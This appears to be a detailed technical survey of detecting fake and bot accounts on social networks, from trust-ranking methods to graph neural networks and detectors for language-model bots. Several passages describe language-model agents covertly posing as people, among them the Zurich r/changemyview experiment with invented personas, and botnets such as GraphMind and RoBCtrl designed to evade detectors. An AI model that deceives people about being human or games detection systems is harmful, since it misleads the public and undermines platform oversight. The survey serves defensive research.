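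In simulated attacks on the Facebook network, ACL with about 41,000 attack edges did roughly as well as SybilLimit with 8,000. In another test with 10,000 Sybils and 50,000 attack edges, ACL was almost perfect. Alvisi and colleagues created those attack edges by turning honest accounts into Sybils that kept their existing friends. At the network's average of 26 friends per account, about 2,000 converted accounts would have held all 50,000 attack edges, leaving the other 8,000 Sybils with none. Spreading the same edges across all 10,000 Sybils would be a much harder test.

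The choice of algorithm also matters. Viswanath and colleagues tried an ordinary community-detection method that repeatedly adds the account that gives the group the lowest conductance. Alvisi and colleagues later showed that two attack edges could be enough for it to admit an entire Sybil region.

Whitelisting does not help against a persona that has become part of the community. If an agent spends a year in the gardening group and befriends most of the members, the graph shows it as one of them, and ACL will whitelist it.

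### Renren's isolated Sybils

Most of these tests joined a simulated group of Sybils to a real network. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) studied how real Sybils behave. Renren, which had 220 million users, gave them data on about 660,000 accounts it had banned as Sybils by February 2011.

More than 70% of these Sybils had no link to any other Sybil (the article's detailed analysis puts it at 80%), and most of the rest had only a few. The largest connected group contained 63,541 Sybils with 134,941 links among them, but its members had 9.8 million links to real users, about 155 each. The group's conductance was therefore 0.97. In Alvisi's Facebook network, the weakest boundary between honest communities had a conductance of 0.02.

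Even this group seems to have formed by accident. Yang and colleagues looked at the order in which 1,000 of its members had made friends and found links to other Sybils scattered almost at random among links to real people. The operators' software targeted popular users, and successful Sybils were popular. Because Sybils also accepted nearly every request, they sometimes befriended one another without their operators intending it.

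Alvisi and colleagues simulated a Renren-style attack on their Facebook network, giving isolated Sybils many real friends each. All five methods they tried did worse than guessing, with AUCs from 0.34 to 0.49. ACL, which had withstood the other attacks well, scored 0.37. This is probably because Sybils with many real friends are closer to the centre of the network than many honest people are.

Graph methods need a sparse boundary between Sybils and honest accounts. *SybilBelief* (2013), which introduced a method that uses both known Sybils and known honest accounts, points out that Tuenti's network had such a boundary and Renren's did not. Results from one platform may therefore not hold on another.

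Renren's Sybils were still easy to catch by other means. In a sample of 1,000 Sybils and 1,000 normal users, people accepted only 26% of the Sybils' friend requests, against 79% of those from normal users. The Sybils also sent far more requests, and the people they approached rarely knew one another. Yang and colleagues combined these three signals in a simple rule that flagged an account if it sent more than 20 requests in the measurement period, had fewer than half of them accepted, and had a clustering coefficient below 0.01. The rule caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal users. At those rates, if 2% of a platform's accounts were Sybils, about 80% of the flagged accounts would be Sybils. Renren used an adjusted version of the rule to ban nearly 100,000 accounts in six months.

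The 26% acceptance rate is for Sybils that Renren had already caught, mostly spammers who approached strangers in bulk. Yang and colleagues excluded inactive accounts and fakes that behaved like normal users. An agent that makes ten friends in a month, all from the same hobby group, would trigger none of the three signals.

Alvisi and colleagues thought that such checks could make graph methods useful again. Suppose real people accept 10% of a Sybil's requests and the platform flags any account with an acceptance rate below 50%. The Sybil can raise its rate by befriending other Sybils, but Alvisi and colleagues calculated that it needs at least seven such links for each real friend. The checks would therefore push the operator into building the dense Sybil region that random walks can find. The operator does not need these extra links if real people accept at least half the requests.

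Automated accounts were gaining real friends before language models existed. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment from early 2011 in which 100 automated accounts sent friend requests to about 9,600 Facebook users, one request per user. About a third of the users accepted. The rate was as high as 80% among users who shared at least 11 friends with the account, so each new friend makes the next one easier to gain.

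### Discounting links to people who accept strangers

Boshmaf and colleagues concluded from that experiment that some people are much more likely than others to accept a fake account, and that a platform can learn who they are. They called real users who had accepted fakes "victims" and built a detection system, Íntegro, that gives less weight to the links of likely victims.

Íntegro first trains a classifier on real users who have received requests from known fakes. The classifier gives every account a score *p* between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a victim, using cheap features such as gender, number of friends and time since the last update. The link between accounts *u* and *v* then gets the weight

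w(u, v) = min{1, 2 × (1 − max(p(u), p(v)))}.

A link keeps its full weight of 1 if neither person scores above 0.5. If one of them scores 0.95, the weight is 0.1. Íntegro then spreads trust much as SybilRank does, but in proportion to the links' weights.

In the earlier graph of eight accounts, D has the only attack edge, to the Sybil W. Suppose the classifier gives D a score of 0.95 and everyone else 0.5 or less. D's four links now weigh 0.1 each, or 0.4 in total, so D keeps the remaining 60% of its trust in each round under Íntegro. After three rounds starting from A, the Sybils hold 1.2% of the trust instead of 12%. The lowest honest score, now D's, is 37 times the highest Sybil score, up from about four times.

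D ranks a little lower for having accepted a stranger, as would a sociable person whom the classifier mistook for a victim. But the classifier doesn't have to be very good. If it gives everyone 0.5, all the links keep their full weight and the result is the same as SybilRank's. The classifiers reached AUCs of only 0.70 on Facebook profiles and 0.76 on Tuenti profiles.

When Boshmaf and colleagues ran both methods at Tuenti, 95% of the 20,000 accounts that Íntegro ranked lowest were fake, against 43% for SybilRank. SybilRank had done much better in an earlier test at Tuenti, in 2011, when nearly all of the 50,000 accounts it ranked lowest were fake. The fakes may have become better at making friends between the tests, but the two tests also used different snapshots of the network.

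Íntegro resists manipulation better than a classifier of fake accounts, because operators control their fakes' behaviour but not their victims'. However, Íntegro's own classifier learns from people who fell for earlier fakes, and those people tended to have many friends and accept requests freely. If an agent wins over a cautious person by helping with a tax form over several weeks, that person may get a low vulnerability score, and the attack edge keeps its full weight. To correct this, the platform would need examples of people who had accepted agents, so it would have to catch some of the agents first.

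Íntegro's guarantee also assumes that attack edges land at random. *Minimizing Trust Leaks for Robust Sybil Detection* (Höner, Nakajima and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and works out the attack that would draw the most trust out of SybilRank and Íntegro. It then proposes a defence that uses accounts with known labels to adjust link weights so that less trust leaks to the Sybils. This defence also needs correctly labelled examples.

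### Learning from who accepts and who refuses

A friend request gives a platform information even when nobody accepts it. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) uses this information to detect new fake accounts on Facebook, which have too few friends for a random walk to classify. Its method, SybilEdge, is based on whom a new account sends requests to and how each of those people responds.

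This detection method relies on differences in how users respond to friend requests and in who sends them requests. More than a third of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept a request from one kind of account, real or fake, as from the other. Some were eight times as likely to accept a request from a real account as from a fake one. Real and fake accounts also sent requests to different people, and 65% of users were at least 1.5 times as likely to be chosen by one kind of account as by the other.

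SybilEdge combines these clues with Bayes' theorem. Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, so the odds that a given one is fake are 1 to 19. The account sends two requests:

- **Ana** accepts 80% of requests from real accounts and 10% of those from fakes, and both kinds are equally likely to approach her. She refuses. Fakes get this answer 90% of the time and real accounts 20% of the time, so the odds rise by a factor of 4.5.
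- **Ben** accepts everyone, so his yes carries no information. But fakes are three times as likely as real accounts to approach him, so the odds triple.

The odds are now 13.5 to 19, or a probability of about 42%. If Ana had accepted, her answer would have divided the odds by eight, and the probability would be about 2%. SybilEdge also gives less weight to people who have answered only a few requests from accounts with known labels, because a few answers aren't enough to estimate their habits reliably.

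Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of friend requests and tested it on accounts that were at most a week old. For accounts that had sent more than 15 requests, its AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.80 when it used only people's responses and ignored whom the account had approached. The share of requests refused, which had worked so well on Renren, generally gave an AUC below 0.7. Many of Facebook's fake accounts were rarely or never refused, so this simple signal had already weakened before AI agents arrived. In a comparison limited to one country with about a million users, SybilEdge consistently beat SybilRank and two other graph methods.

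This is very good evidence that choosy users can help detect ordinary fakes, but weaker evidence that they can help detect agents. An operator gains nothing by befriending users who accept anyone, but each choosy user an agent wins over counts strongly in the agent's favour. Agents can also choose their targets by reading what people write, so their choices look more like those of someone with a real interest in the subject.

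The labels are a more serious problem. Breuer and colleagues took them from Facebook's own classifiers, which had at least a month to judge each account. If those classifiers miss an agent, SybilEdge's training data counts everyone who accepted the agent's friend requests as having accepted a real user. The AUC of 0.91 therefore measures how well SybilEdge predicts the label Facebook later assigns, not how often that label is wrong.

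### Testing people's resistance

A platform could also test directly which users accept friend requests from fake accounts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan proposed in 2025 that the platform send requests from dummy accounts to a limited number of users and record who refuses. They call a user resistant if the user refuses all requests from Sybils, and non-resistant if the user accepts them all.

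Resistant users can help the platform identify other honest users. If Ana is honest and resistant, anyone whose request she has accepted must be honest too. If one of those people is also resistant, everyone whose request that person has accepted must be honest as well, and so on. Links to non-resistant users are potential attack edges, so the platform can give those links less weight. In a test on a Facebook network, about 20% of the links this method flagged were real attack edges.

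In their simulation, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan made a quarter of the users non-resistant, based on an earlier study in which students at a large university received friend requests from fake Facebook profiles. Of the students, 18% accepted immediately, 30% declined, and 52% had not decided after two weeks. The Sybils copied part of the real network and sent requests in one of three ways: at random, to popular and previously receptive users, or to people near the accounts they had copied.

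The platform tested a number of users equal to 1% of the honest accounts. Adding the honest accounts it found improved an existing detector, SybilSCAR, in all three cases. Its AUC rose from 0.924 to 0.988 against random requests, and from 0.876 to 0.954 when the Sybils targeted popular and receptive users. Giving less weight to potential attack edges as well did not reliably help, and it lowered the AUC from 0.954 to 0.944 in the latter case.

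In the same experiment, a simple statistical classifier that used properties such as each account's number of links reached an AUC of 1.00 in two of the three cases before anyone had tested any users. This is a reason for caution, because the simulated Sybils evidently differed from honest accounts in some obvious way, and a real operator's accounts might not.

Agents also make it harder to treat resistance as a fixed trait. A dummy account tests how Ana responds to a request from a stranger. She may refuse it and still accept one from an agent that has been discussing her photographs with her for three weeks. If the platform treats her as resistant because she refused the dummy, it will declare the agent honest. If the agent passes its own resistance test, the platform will also declare honest anyone the agent appears to vouch for, and an operator could easily make an agent refuse requests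 from strangers. To avoid this, the platform would have to send dummies that built real relationships with its users under false pretences, which few users would forgive.

### Networks where nobody has to accept

Everything so far depends on a person deciding whether to accept a friend request, but on X, Instagram and TikTok an account can usually follow people without their approval. If an agent follows 1,000 strangers, a graph that ignores direction gains 1,000 attack edges. On the Facebook network that Alvisi and colleagues studied, 64 such agents would create enough attack edges to reach the conductance threshold, but the edges would not be spread over the whole Sybil region, as the theorem requires.

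A platform could keep only mutual follows. These resemble friendships, but many people follow back out of politeness, and the platform would lose most of its data about people who read a lot and have few followers. It could instead let trust flow only from a follower to the account followed, so that Sybils gain trust only when real people follow them. This is more sensible, but SybilRank's division by the number of links no longer corrects properly for popularity, because an account's long-run share of trust then depends on the whole pattern of who follows whom. Trust also gets stuck at accounts that follow nobody. GANG and other methods are designed for one-way graphs, but a follow is still a much weaker sign of trust than a confirmed friendship.

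Reddit provides even less evidence of friendship, because its users mostly meet in forums devoted to a subject and routinely reply to strangers. If researchers draw a link whenever one user replies to another, an agent can create attack edges by replying to real users. They could count only replies from real people to the agent, but an angry argument would then count as a friendship.

Viswanath and colleagues suggested in 2010 that activity might reveal which links were real, because even people who accept every friend request exchange messages with only a few of their friends. That made sense when a conversation took up an operator's time. Agents can now hold the conversations, so messages are no longer good evidence that a person is behind the account.

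### Whether people accept agents

The 2011 Facebook experiment used scripted accounts that did not need to hold a conversation. The best-known field test with language models took place on Reddit, where users can reply to each other without first accepting a friend request. Researchers at the University of Zurich chose r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

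Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. The comments came from three setups. In the first, the model received only the post it was answering. In the second, it also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model had inferred from their posting history. In the third, the researchers had trained the model on comments that had earned deltas.

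In their draft report, the researchers wrote that the three versions earned deltas for 17%, 18% and 9% of their comments, against about 3% for ordinary users. They also wrote that no forum user had suggested that AI was behind the accounts. The comparison with ordinary users is rough, since people choose which posts to answer and often write only a line or two. A researcher also checked each comment before it went up, so the accounts had more human supervision than a typical agent-run account. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that model-written comments can pass as human and persuade people in a forum full of experienced debaters.

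The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told the forum's members in April 2025. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments, and nobody had consented to take part. Some comments also claimed experiences that the model could not have had. One account posed as a rape victim, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The researchers argued that the subject's importance justified the study and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. The moderators replied that people had come to the forum to talk to other people, and they filed a complaint with the university. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The moderators had the better case, because the researchers could have recruited volunteers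 and told them that some of the commenters might be AI.

The experiment measured persuasion, not how often people would accept an agent as a friend. The Iranian campaign's nearly 80,000 followers are more relevant evidence, though some may have been fake, and following a political account takes much less trust than confirming a friendship. But on platforms built around one-way follows, an operator doesn't need more trust than that to reach an audience.

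## Graph neural networks trained on labelled bots, and how bots evade them

Trust ranking works poorly once fake accounts have many connections to real users, and such connections are easy to get on networks built around one-way follows. A platform that has already caught many bots can instead train a model to distinguish them from ordinary accounts. A graph neural network does this using an account's own features and those of the accounts around it. It can catch a bot with hundreds of real friends, as long as the bot resembles earlier ones in some other way.

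### Message passing

Every account starts with a list of numbers that describe it, such as its age in days, its follower count and a numerical summary of its posts. The network then updates each list by mixing in the lists of the account's neighbours, a step called message passing. With a single number per account, a simple version is

h′(v) = σ(a · h(v) + b · average of h(u) over v's neighbours u).

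Here h(v) is the account's current number and h′(v) is its new one. The model learns the weights *a* and *b* in training, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, which lets several layers detect patterns that a single weighted sum would miss. In a real detector, each account has a long list of numbers, and *a* and *b* are tables of weights.

Suppose the number is a rough suspicion score based on an account's profile. P is a carefully written agent persona with a score of 0.2. It is linked to two crude bots, Q (0.9) and R (0.7), which are not linked to each other. We leave out σ and set both weights to 0.5.

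| Account | Neighbours | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Q | P | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| R | P | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.475 |

P's neighbours average 0.8, so its new score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. If the detector flags everything above 0.4, it now catches P because of its neighbours. After the second layer, Q's score also depends on R's, because the first layer mixed R's score into P's. The three scores are already getting closer, and with many layers all accounts would look much the same, just as SybilRank's scores even out if it runs for too long.

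Training starts with arbitrary weights. The model scores accounts whose labels are known, and a program measures how far the scores are from the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. These steps repeat many thousands of times.

The main designs differ in how they treat neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages them, roughly as described above. A graph attention network (GAT) learns to give some neighbours more weight than others, and GraphSAGE uses only a sample of them.

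These basic designs treat all links alike. BotRGCN, a 2021 Twitter bot detector, was among the first to distinguish between kinds of link. As Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe it, BotRGCN combines an account's profile and posts into one list of numbers, then applies separate weights to each type of relation. Suppose P follows Q, and R follows P. If the model has learned a weight of 0.4 for accounts that P follows and 0.1 for its followers, P's new score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.53. If both links were reversed, it would be 0.47. The distinction is useful because operators choose whom their bots follow, but have less control over who follows them.

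### Learned patterns instead of a guarantee

Message passing in a graph neural network resembles SybilRank's rounds. But SybilRank does the same arithmetic on every social network, so Cao and colleagues could prove a limit on how many Sybils rank highly. A trained graph neural network has no such limit. Its weights depend on what past bots looked like, so an operator whose bots look different might get any number of them through.

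Random walks and trained networks therefore fail on different accounts. A trained network could catch Renren's isolated Sybils, which random walks missed because they had many real friends, by recognising how they sent friend requests. It could also miss a thousand new personas with almost no real friends, if their profiles and habits differ from those in the training data. The platform would not notice, because it measures the detector's accuracy only on bots it already knows about.

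Most of these models learn to tell bots from people. They may also pick up signs that accounts share an operator, but nobody has trained them to find shared operators.

### TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22

Much of this research relies on two collections of Twitter accounts, TwiBot-20 and the far larger TwiBot-22. TwiBot-20 covers users interested in politics, business, entertainment and sports. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran BotRGCN on both collections.

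| | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts labelled human | 5,237 | 860,057 |
| Accounts labelled bot | 6,589 | 139,943 |
| Labelling | Manual | Weak |
| BotRGCN accuracy | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| BotRGCN F1 | 86.6% | 57.6% |

Weak labelling uses rough automatic rules to label accounts instead of having a person judge each one. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

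Qiao and colleagues think low-quality labels probably caused the poor scores on TwiBot-22. They may be right, but the rarity of bots could explain much of the fall in F1. A detector with 87% recall and a 13% false positive rate has an F1 of about 88% when 56% of accounts are bots, as in TwiBot-20. The same detector's F1 is about 65% when 14% are bots, as in TwiBot-22, even if the labels are equally good.

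Label errors can distort a detector's measured score. Suppose a collection has 1,000 real bots and 9,000 people, and a careless rule labels 5% of the people as bots. The collection then appears to hold 1,450 bots. A perfect detector would flag the 1,000 real ones and appear to miss the other 450, for a recall of 69% and an F1 of 82%. A worse detector that had learned the careless rule would score higher.

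Manual labels can also be unreliable. Qiao and colleagues cite an earlier test in which crowd workers labelled social spambots with less than 24% accuracy. Labelling errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones, because a model can learn to repeat them and the test will count its mistakes as correct.

The graphs are also incomplete. TwiBot-20 contains 229,580 accounts but only 227,979 links, about one per account, and only 5% of the accounts have labels. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan point out that a model can learn little from the links between labelled accounts when those accounts are so sparse. Some newer methods need only a few labelled examples because they first learn the general structure of a network from unlabelled accounts, but they do not correct wrong labels.

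### How bots change their neighbourhood

In the three-account example, P's links to Q and R expose it as a bot. The operator can remove that evidence by cutting the links, or dilute it by adding others. If P gains links to four real people who score 0.1 each, the average of its neighbours falls from 0.8 to 0.33, and its own score falls from 0.5 to 0.27, below the threshold. A link to a helper account with an innocent-looking profile also lowers the average. On a network with one-way follows, P can create these links by following other accounts, and a model that ignores the direction of links will count them in full.

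Mixed neighbourhoods can also make a detector mistake real people for bots. Someone with a score of 0.1 whose only link is to Q would end up at 0.5 and get flagged. *RABot* (2026) describes how links between people and bots carry bot features into otherwise harmless neighbourhoods, and how deeper networks spread and amplify them. Its program learns by trial and error how to modify the graph before classifying anyone. Another detector, BotSCL, learns for each feature separately how much to take from each neighbour, so a linked person and bot need not end up looking alike.

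*What Does the Bot Say?* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used language models to rewrite bots' posts and suggest accounts for the bots to follow or unfollow. Such changes to text and links reduced the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%.

In *RoBCtrl*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) concentrated on links. They trained software that controlled a limited set of bot accounts to choose the new links that would most disrupt detection. The software had no access to the target detectors' inner workings. On TwiBot-20, it added about 9,100 links, 4% of the number already there. On MGTAB, a much denser Twitter collection with 1.7 million links among 10,199 accounts, it added only 0.35%.

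| Detector | TwiBot-20, before | Random links | Chosen links | MGTAB, before | Chosen links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.1% | 78.2% | 71.9% | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| GAT | 85.5% | 85.4% | 54.1% | 73.0% | 72.2% |
| GraphSAGE | 85.4% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 85.7% | 83.4% |

The attack reduced GAT's accuracy on TwiBot-20 to 54.1%, slightly below the 56% it would get by calling every labelled account a bot. Random links had almost no effect, so the choice of links mattered far more than their number.

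The attack barely affected GraphSAGE, which Yang, Zeng and colleagues attribute to its sampling, since this leaves out most of the few added links. But sampling is not a dependable defence. GraphSAGE's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 56.6% on Cresci-15, a small, sparse dataset where the attack added 15% more links.

MGTAB's apparent robustness is probably due in part to its density, since a few new links change little for an account that already has hundreds. But GAT's result there is not evidence of robustness, because people make up 73% of MGTAB's labelled accounts and GAT's 73.0% accuracy before the attack was no better than labelling every account human.

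A much smaller change can also seem to work. In *My Brother Helps Me*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023) protected a bot by adding one helper account, linked only to the bot or to one of its neighbours, without changing any existing accounts or links. A relational detector similar in design to BotRGCN then classified 73.7% of the protected bots on TwiBot-22 as human, and a GCN classified 94.0% as human. On the older Cresci-15 collection, the figure was about 95% or 96% for all four detectors they attacked. On average, the detectors flagged at most 13% of the helper accounts.

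These success rates are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the target bots each detector missed before the attack. A detector with an F1 below 60% misses many bots even without an attack. When they replaced the designed helper with a copy of the target bot, the relational detector still classified 74.9% of the targets as human. When they attached the helper at a random point, the figure was 74.4%. Either almost any helper works, or many of these bots would have passed as human without one. The design made the helper itself harder to detect, since the relational detector flagged 35% of the copies. It also helped against the GCN, where attacks using copies succeeded 86.0% of the time.

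Attackers can also evade detection without changing the graph. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe an attack that alters only the numbers in a bot's profile, such as its follower count, and keeps them within the range of real accounts. They then retrained the detector on the fakes it had missed, which made it more robust without reducing its accuracy. This kind of retraining again depends on catching some of the fakes first.

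### Botnets run by language models

The attacks above modify traditional bots. Researchers have also built whole networks of agents from scratch, so they know for certain which accounts are fake.

Qiao and colleagues recreated six Reddit news forums, using a year of posts by 1,907 real users, and added 1,000 agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agents had to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and US politics, and to chat about other news as cover. Their activity statistics followed those of real users, and they chose which posts to answer. In the resulting dataset, BotSim-24, a link between two accounts means that one commented on the other's post or comment.

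A detector that read only the text classified 50.8% of BotSim-24's accounts correctly, fewer than the 65.6% it would have got right by labelling every account human. BotRGCN, a graph neural network, classified 89.9% correctly. Qiao and colleagues conclude that language models can imitate a person's writing more easily than a person's relationships.

They also found that the high score partly reflects how the dataset was built. The real users had written their comments before the agents existed, so the agents could reply to people but no person ever replied to an agent. A model that treats the two directions separately can use this difference to identify bots. On TwiBot-20, by contrast, links from people to bots make up 14.7% of all links in a sample of similar size. When Qiao and colleagues reversed a random share of BotSim-24's links to mimic people answering agents, BotRGCN's performance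 at first declined. It recovered when they reversed many more, because an excess of such links is also a pattern the model can detect. Real people often responded to the comments that the Zurich researchers posted on r/changemyview, so a platform should not rely on a lack of human replies to identify agents.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, trained a bot called EvoBot and a detector against each other, so that each improvement in the detector forced the bot to write more like a person. They used a small dataset and say that keeping such a system stable at real-world scale remains a major challenge. The better writing did little to hide the bots' position in the network, where most had a single follower and none had more than four. BotRGCN identified 88.5% of accounts correctly.

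That last figure and the description of EvoBot's followers come from *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces GraphMind to remove this weakness. One of GraphMind's two modules makes agents respond differently to close and distant contacts. The other adds follows between separate communities, because earlier botnets left most agents isolated. In the finished network, the average distance between two agents is 4.77 steps, close to the 4.7 that an earlier study found among Facebook users. In the earlier botnets, fewer than 2% of pairs had any path between them.

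Bu and colleagues combined 1,000 of these bots with 1,000 people from TwiBot-20, so that guessing should be right half the time. They report the following accuracies:

| Detector | BotSim-24 | EvoBot | GraphMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50.8% | 58.8% | 50.8% |
| GCN | 72.7% | 78.1% | 61.9% |
| GAT | 80.3% | 75.7% | 76.8% |
| BotRGCN | 89.9% | 88.5% | 72.4% |

BotRGCN scored an F1 of 67.6% on GraphMind. If this is the F1 for bots and the test set was balanced, BotRGCN caught about 58% of the bots and wrongly flagged about 13% of the people. At those rates, on a platform where agents run 2% of accounts, only about 8% of the accounts it flagged would be run by agents.

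### How far to trust the GraphMind result

The 89.9% and 72.4% figures may come from different kinds of test, so the drop between them may not show the effect of a more human-like network. Bu and colleagues give the same BotSim-24 scores that Qiao and colleagues had published after training and testing each detector on BotSim-24 itself. For GraphMind, Bu and colleagues describe the training in two ways. They say that they split each dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing, but also that they trained the detectors on TwiBot-22 and then tested them on each botnet.

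If the detector was trained on TwiBot-22, the result mostly shows how poorly it generalizes to new data. In the paper's own table, BotRGCN's F1 is only 58.4% on TwiBot-22 itself. A detector that struggles on the dataset it was trained on could easily do poorly on a new one, whatever the network's structure.

Other figures are also odd. The table gives two scores for each of four simple classifiers that look only at profile data, and seven of the eight scores for GraphMind are identical to EvoBot's. The two projects built their bots separately, so a copying error seems likely. The graph detectors' scores do not repeat in this way, but it is hard to fully trust the rest of the table. GraphMind is also not harder for every graph detector, since GAT did slightly better on it than on EvoBot.

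Bu and colleagues provide better evidence by removing GraphMind's modules and comparing the results. BotRGCN's accuracy was 72.4% with both modules, 79.8% without the one that varies interactions, and 87.5% without either. Two other relational detectors showed much the same pattern. All the versions presumably went through the same procedure, so confusion about the training data should not matter much.

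Even this comparison has a problem, because the 87.5% accuracy and 83.4% F1 that Bu and colleagues report can't both be right if the test set had equal numbers of bots and people. With 1,000 of each, 87.5% accuracy means 250 mistakes. F1 is lowest if all 250 are missed bots, and even then it is 85.7%. Either the test set had fewer bots than people, in which case guessing could beat 50%, or one of the figures is wrong. It is reasonable to believe that a more human-like network makes bots harder for these detectors to find, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

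Network size limits the threat for now. Bu and colleagues write that beyond about 2,000 agents, the language model can't process the whole network, and the links it proposes become distorted or inconsistent. GraphMind also adds links in bulk, whereas real relationships develop through repeated contact. An operator might get around the size limit by running several smaller networks, but each would need its own connections to real people.

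GraphMind does not test whether bots can form those connections, because its people came from an existing dataset and never decided whether to follow one of its bots. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that a botnet can control its internal structure and still be isolated from the wider graph. Trust ranking looks for this isolation. Suppose 1,000 bots have 20,000 links among themselves and only 500 mutual follows with real people. The group's conductance is 500 ÷ 40,500, or 0.012, well below the 0.020 of the New Orleans Facebook network. The extra internal links that help the bots evade BotRGCN make them easier for SybilRank to find. With 1,000 mutual follows, one for each bot, the conductance would be 0.024, and the group would no longer stand out.

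A platform could therefore run both methods. An operator would then have to get the bots past a trained model and also get real users to befriend most of them. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on GraphMind.

### Detectors built for language-model bots

Newer detectors try to use evidence that fluent writing does not hide. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, train separate models on an account's text, profile, behaviour and position in the graph. Before combining the models' scores, they adjust them so that 0.8, for example, means the same likelihood of being a bot whichever model produced it. Otherwise, a text model that was overconfident about well-written posts could outweigh a graph model with less extreme scores. The final score is a weighted average, and another small model assesses how much the others disagree.

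Suppose a detector gives weights of 0.5 to the graph score, 0.3 to the profile score and 0.2 to the text score. A bot that scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 gets 0.79 overall. If its operator replaces its posts with human writing and the text score falls to 0.1, the total is still 0.63. Qian and colleagues ran a similar test, giving bots text from matched human accounts. The text model got much worse, while the graph model and the combined score held steady. The bots kept their old links, so the test covers existing bots whose text has improved. An agent that also picks its own contacts might lower both the graph score and the combined score.

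*BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a representation of each post's meaning. A program converts each sentence into a small diagram of its concepts and how they relate, which exposes structural patterns in language models' sentences that the wording may hide. BotDMM also tracks an account's posts and links across successive periods. It classified 95.4% of accounts correctly on BotSim-24, compared with 84.4% for BotRGCN. BotRGCN had scored 89.9% in Qiao and colleagues' test on the same collection, so the set-up alone changed its score by more than five points. The test set is also small, so BotDMM's eleven-point lead amounts to roughly 30 accounts.

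In its main test, BotDMM classified accounts as people, traditional bots or language-model bots with 88.3% accuracy, against 78.0% for BotRGCN. Removing the meaning diagrams lowered its accuracy by about two points. Duan and colleagues made the language-model bots by replacing the posts and profile descriptions of 3,000 TwiBot-20 bot accounts with material from Chirper, a social site populated by language-model personas. A detector could therefore do well by learning how Chirper posts differ from tweets. The time periods are also partly guesswork, since Duan and colleagues assumed that each account's list of contacts was in chronological order and cut it into equal parts.

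Language models can also detect bots. Feng and colleagues trained several on 1,000 labelled accounts, had each examine a different kind of evidence, and took a majority vote. The best version beat earlier detectors by up to 9.1%, and the language-model detectors were also more robust against bots that language models had disguised. They cost more to run than an ordinary classifier but need far fewer labels. A platform could reserve them for accounts that a cheaper method has already flagged.

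None of these tests included agents that real people could befriend or ignore. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that BotDMM does not model how language-model bots choose whom to connect with, and they plan to study this next.

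## Spotting automation from an account's text, timing and device

A platform can also judge an account without looking at its neighbours, by using a bot classifier to check for traces that software leaves and people usually don't. Outsiders, such as academic researchers, can see only some of these traces, because profiles and posts are public but device data is not.

| Signal | What a classifier measures | What gave older bots away | Who can see it |
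|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Account age, follower counts, description, photo | Empty or copied profiles, odd follower patterns | Anyone |
| Posting rhythm | Number of posts and the gaps between them | Huge volume, fixed intervals | Anyone |
| Writing | Word choice, hashtags, predictability | Stock phrases, simple replies | Anyone |
| Keys, clicks and cursor | Key timing, scrolling, pointer paths | Identical coordinates, straight lines | The platform |
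| Browser and network | Reported browser, system, screen and fonts; internet address | Missing or contradictory details | The platform |

Most older bots ran fixed scripts, so they repeated themselves. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, describes agents as making varied decisions but often carrying them out mechanically. If so, the public signals, text and posting times, should become less reliable before keystrokes and clicks do, because agents decide what to write and when to post.

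### Botometer and the public signals

The best-known classifier of this kind is Botometer, a free tool from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts from 0 (least bot-like) to 5 (most bot-like). It used more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and connections, and was trained on accounts that people had labelled. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes the bots that such tools caught as posting often and at regular times, connecting to other accounts in unusual ways, and relying on hashtags and repetitive positive words.

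An agent doesn't have to do any of this. A language model can write a plausible profile in seconds, and an operator can buy existing accounts instead of opening new ones, as IntelEye did. Posting rhythm is a slightly better signal because it still exposes agents that run on a timer. But if an agent responds to other people's posts, the gaps between its own posts depend on when those people are active, which leaves little regularity for a timing test to detect.

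### The fox8 botnet

An operator's carelessness made possible the first large test of Botometer against bots that used a modern language model. In 2023, ChatGPT often refused requests with a sentence containing "as an AI language model", and bots that posted its output unfiltered sometimes posted these refusals. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023.

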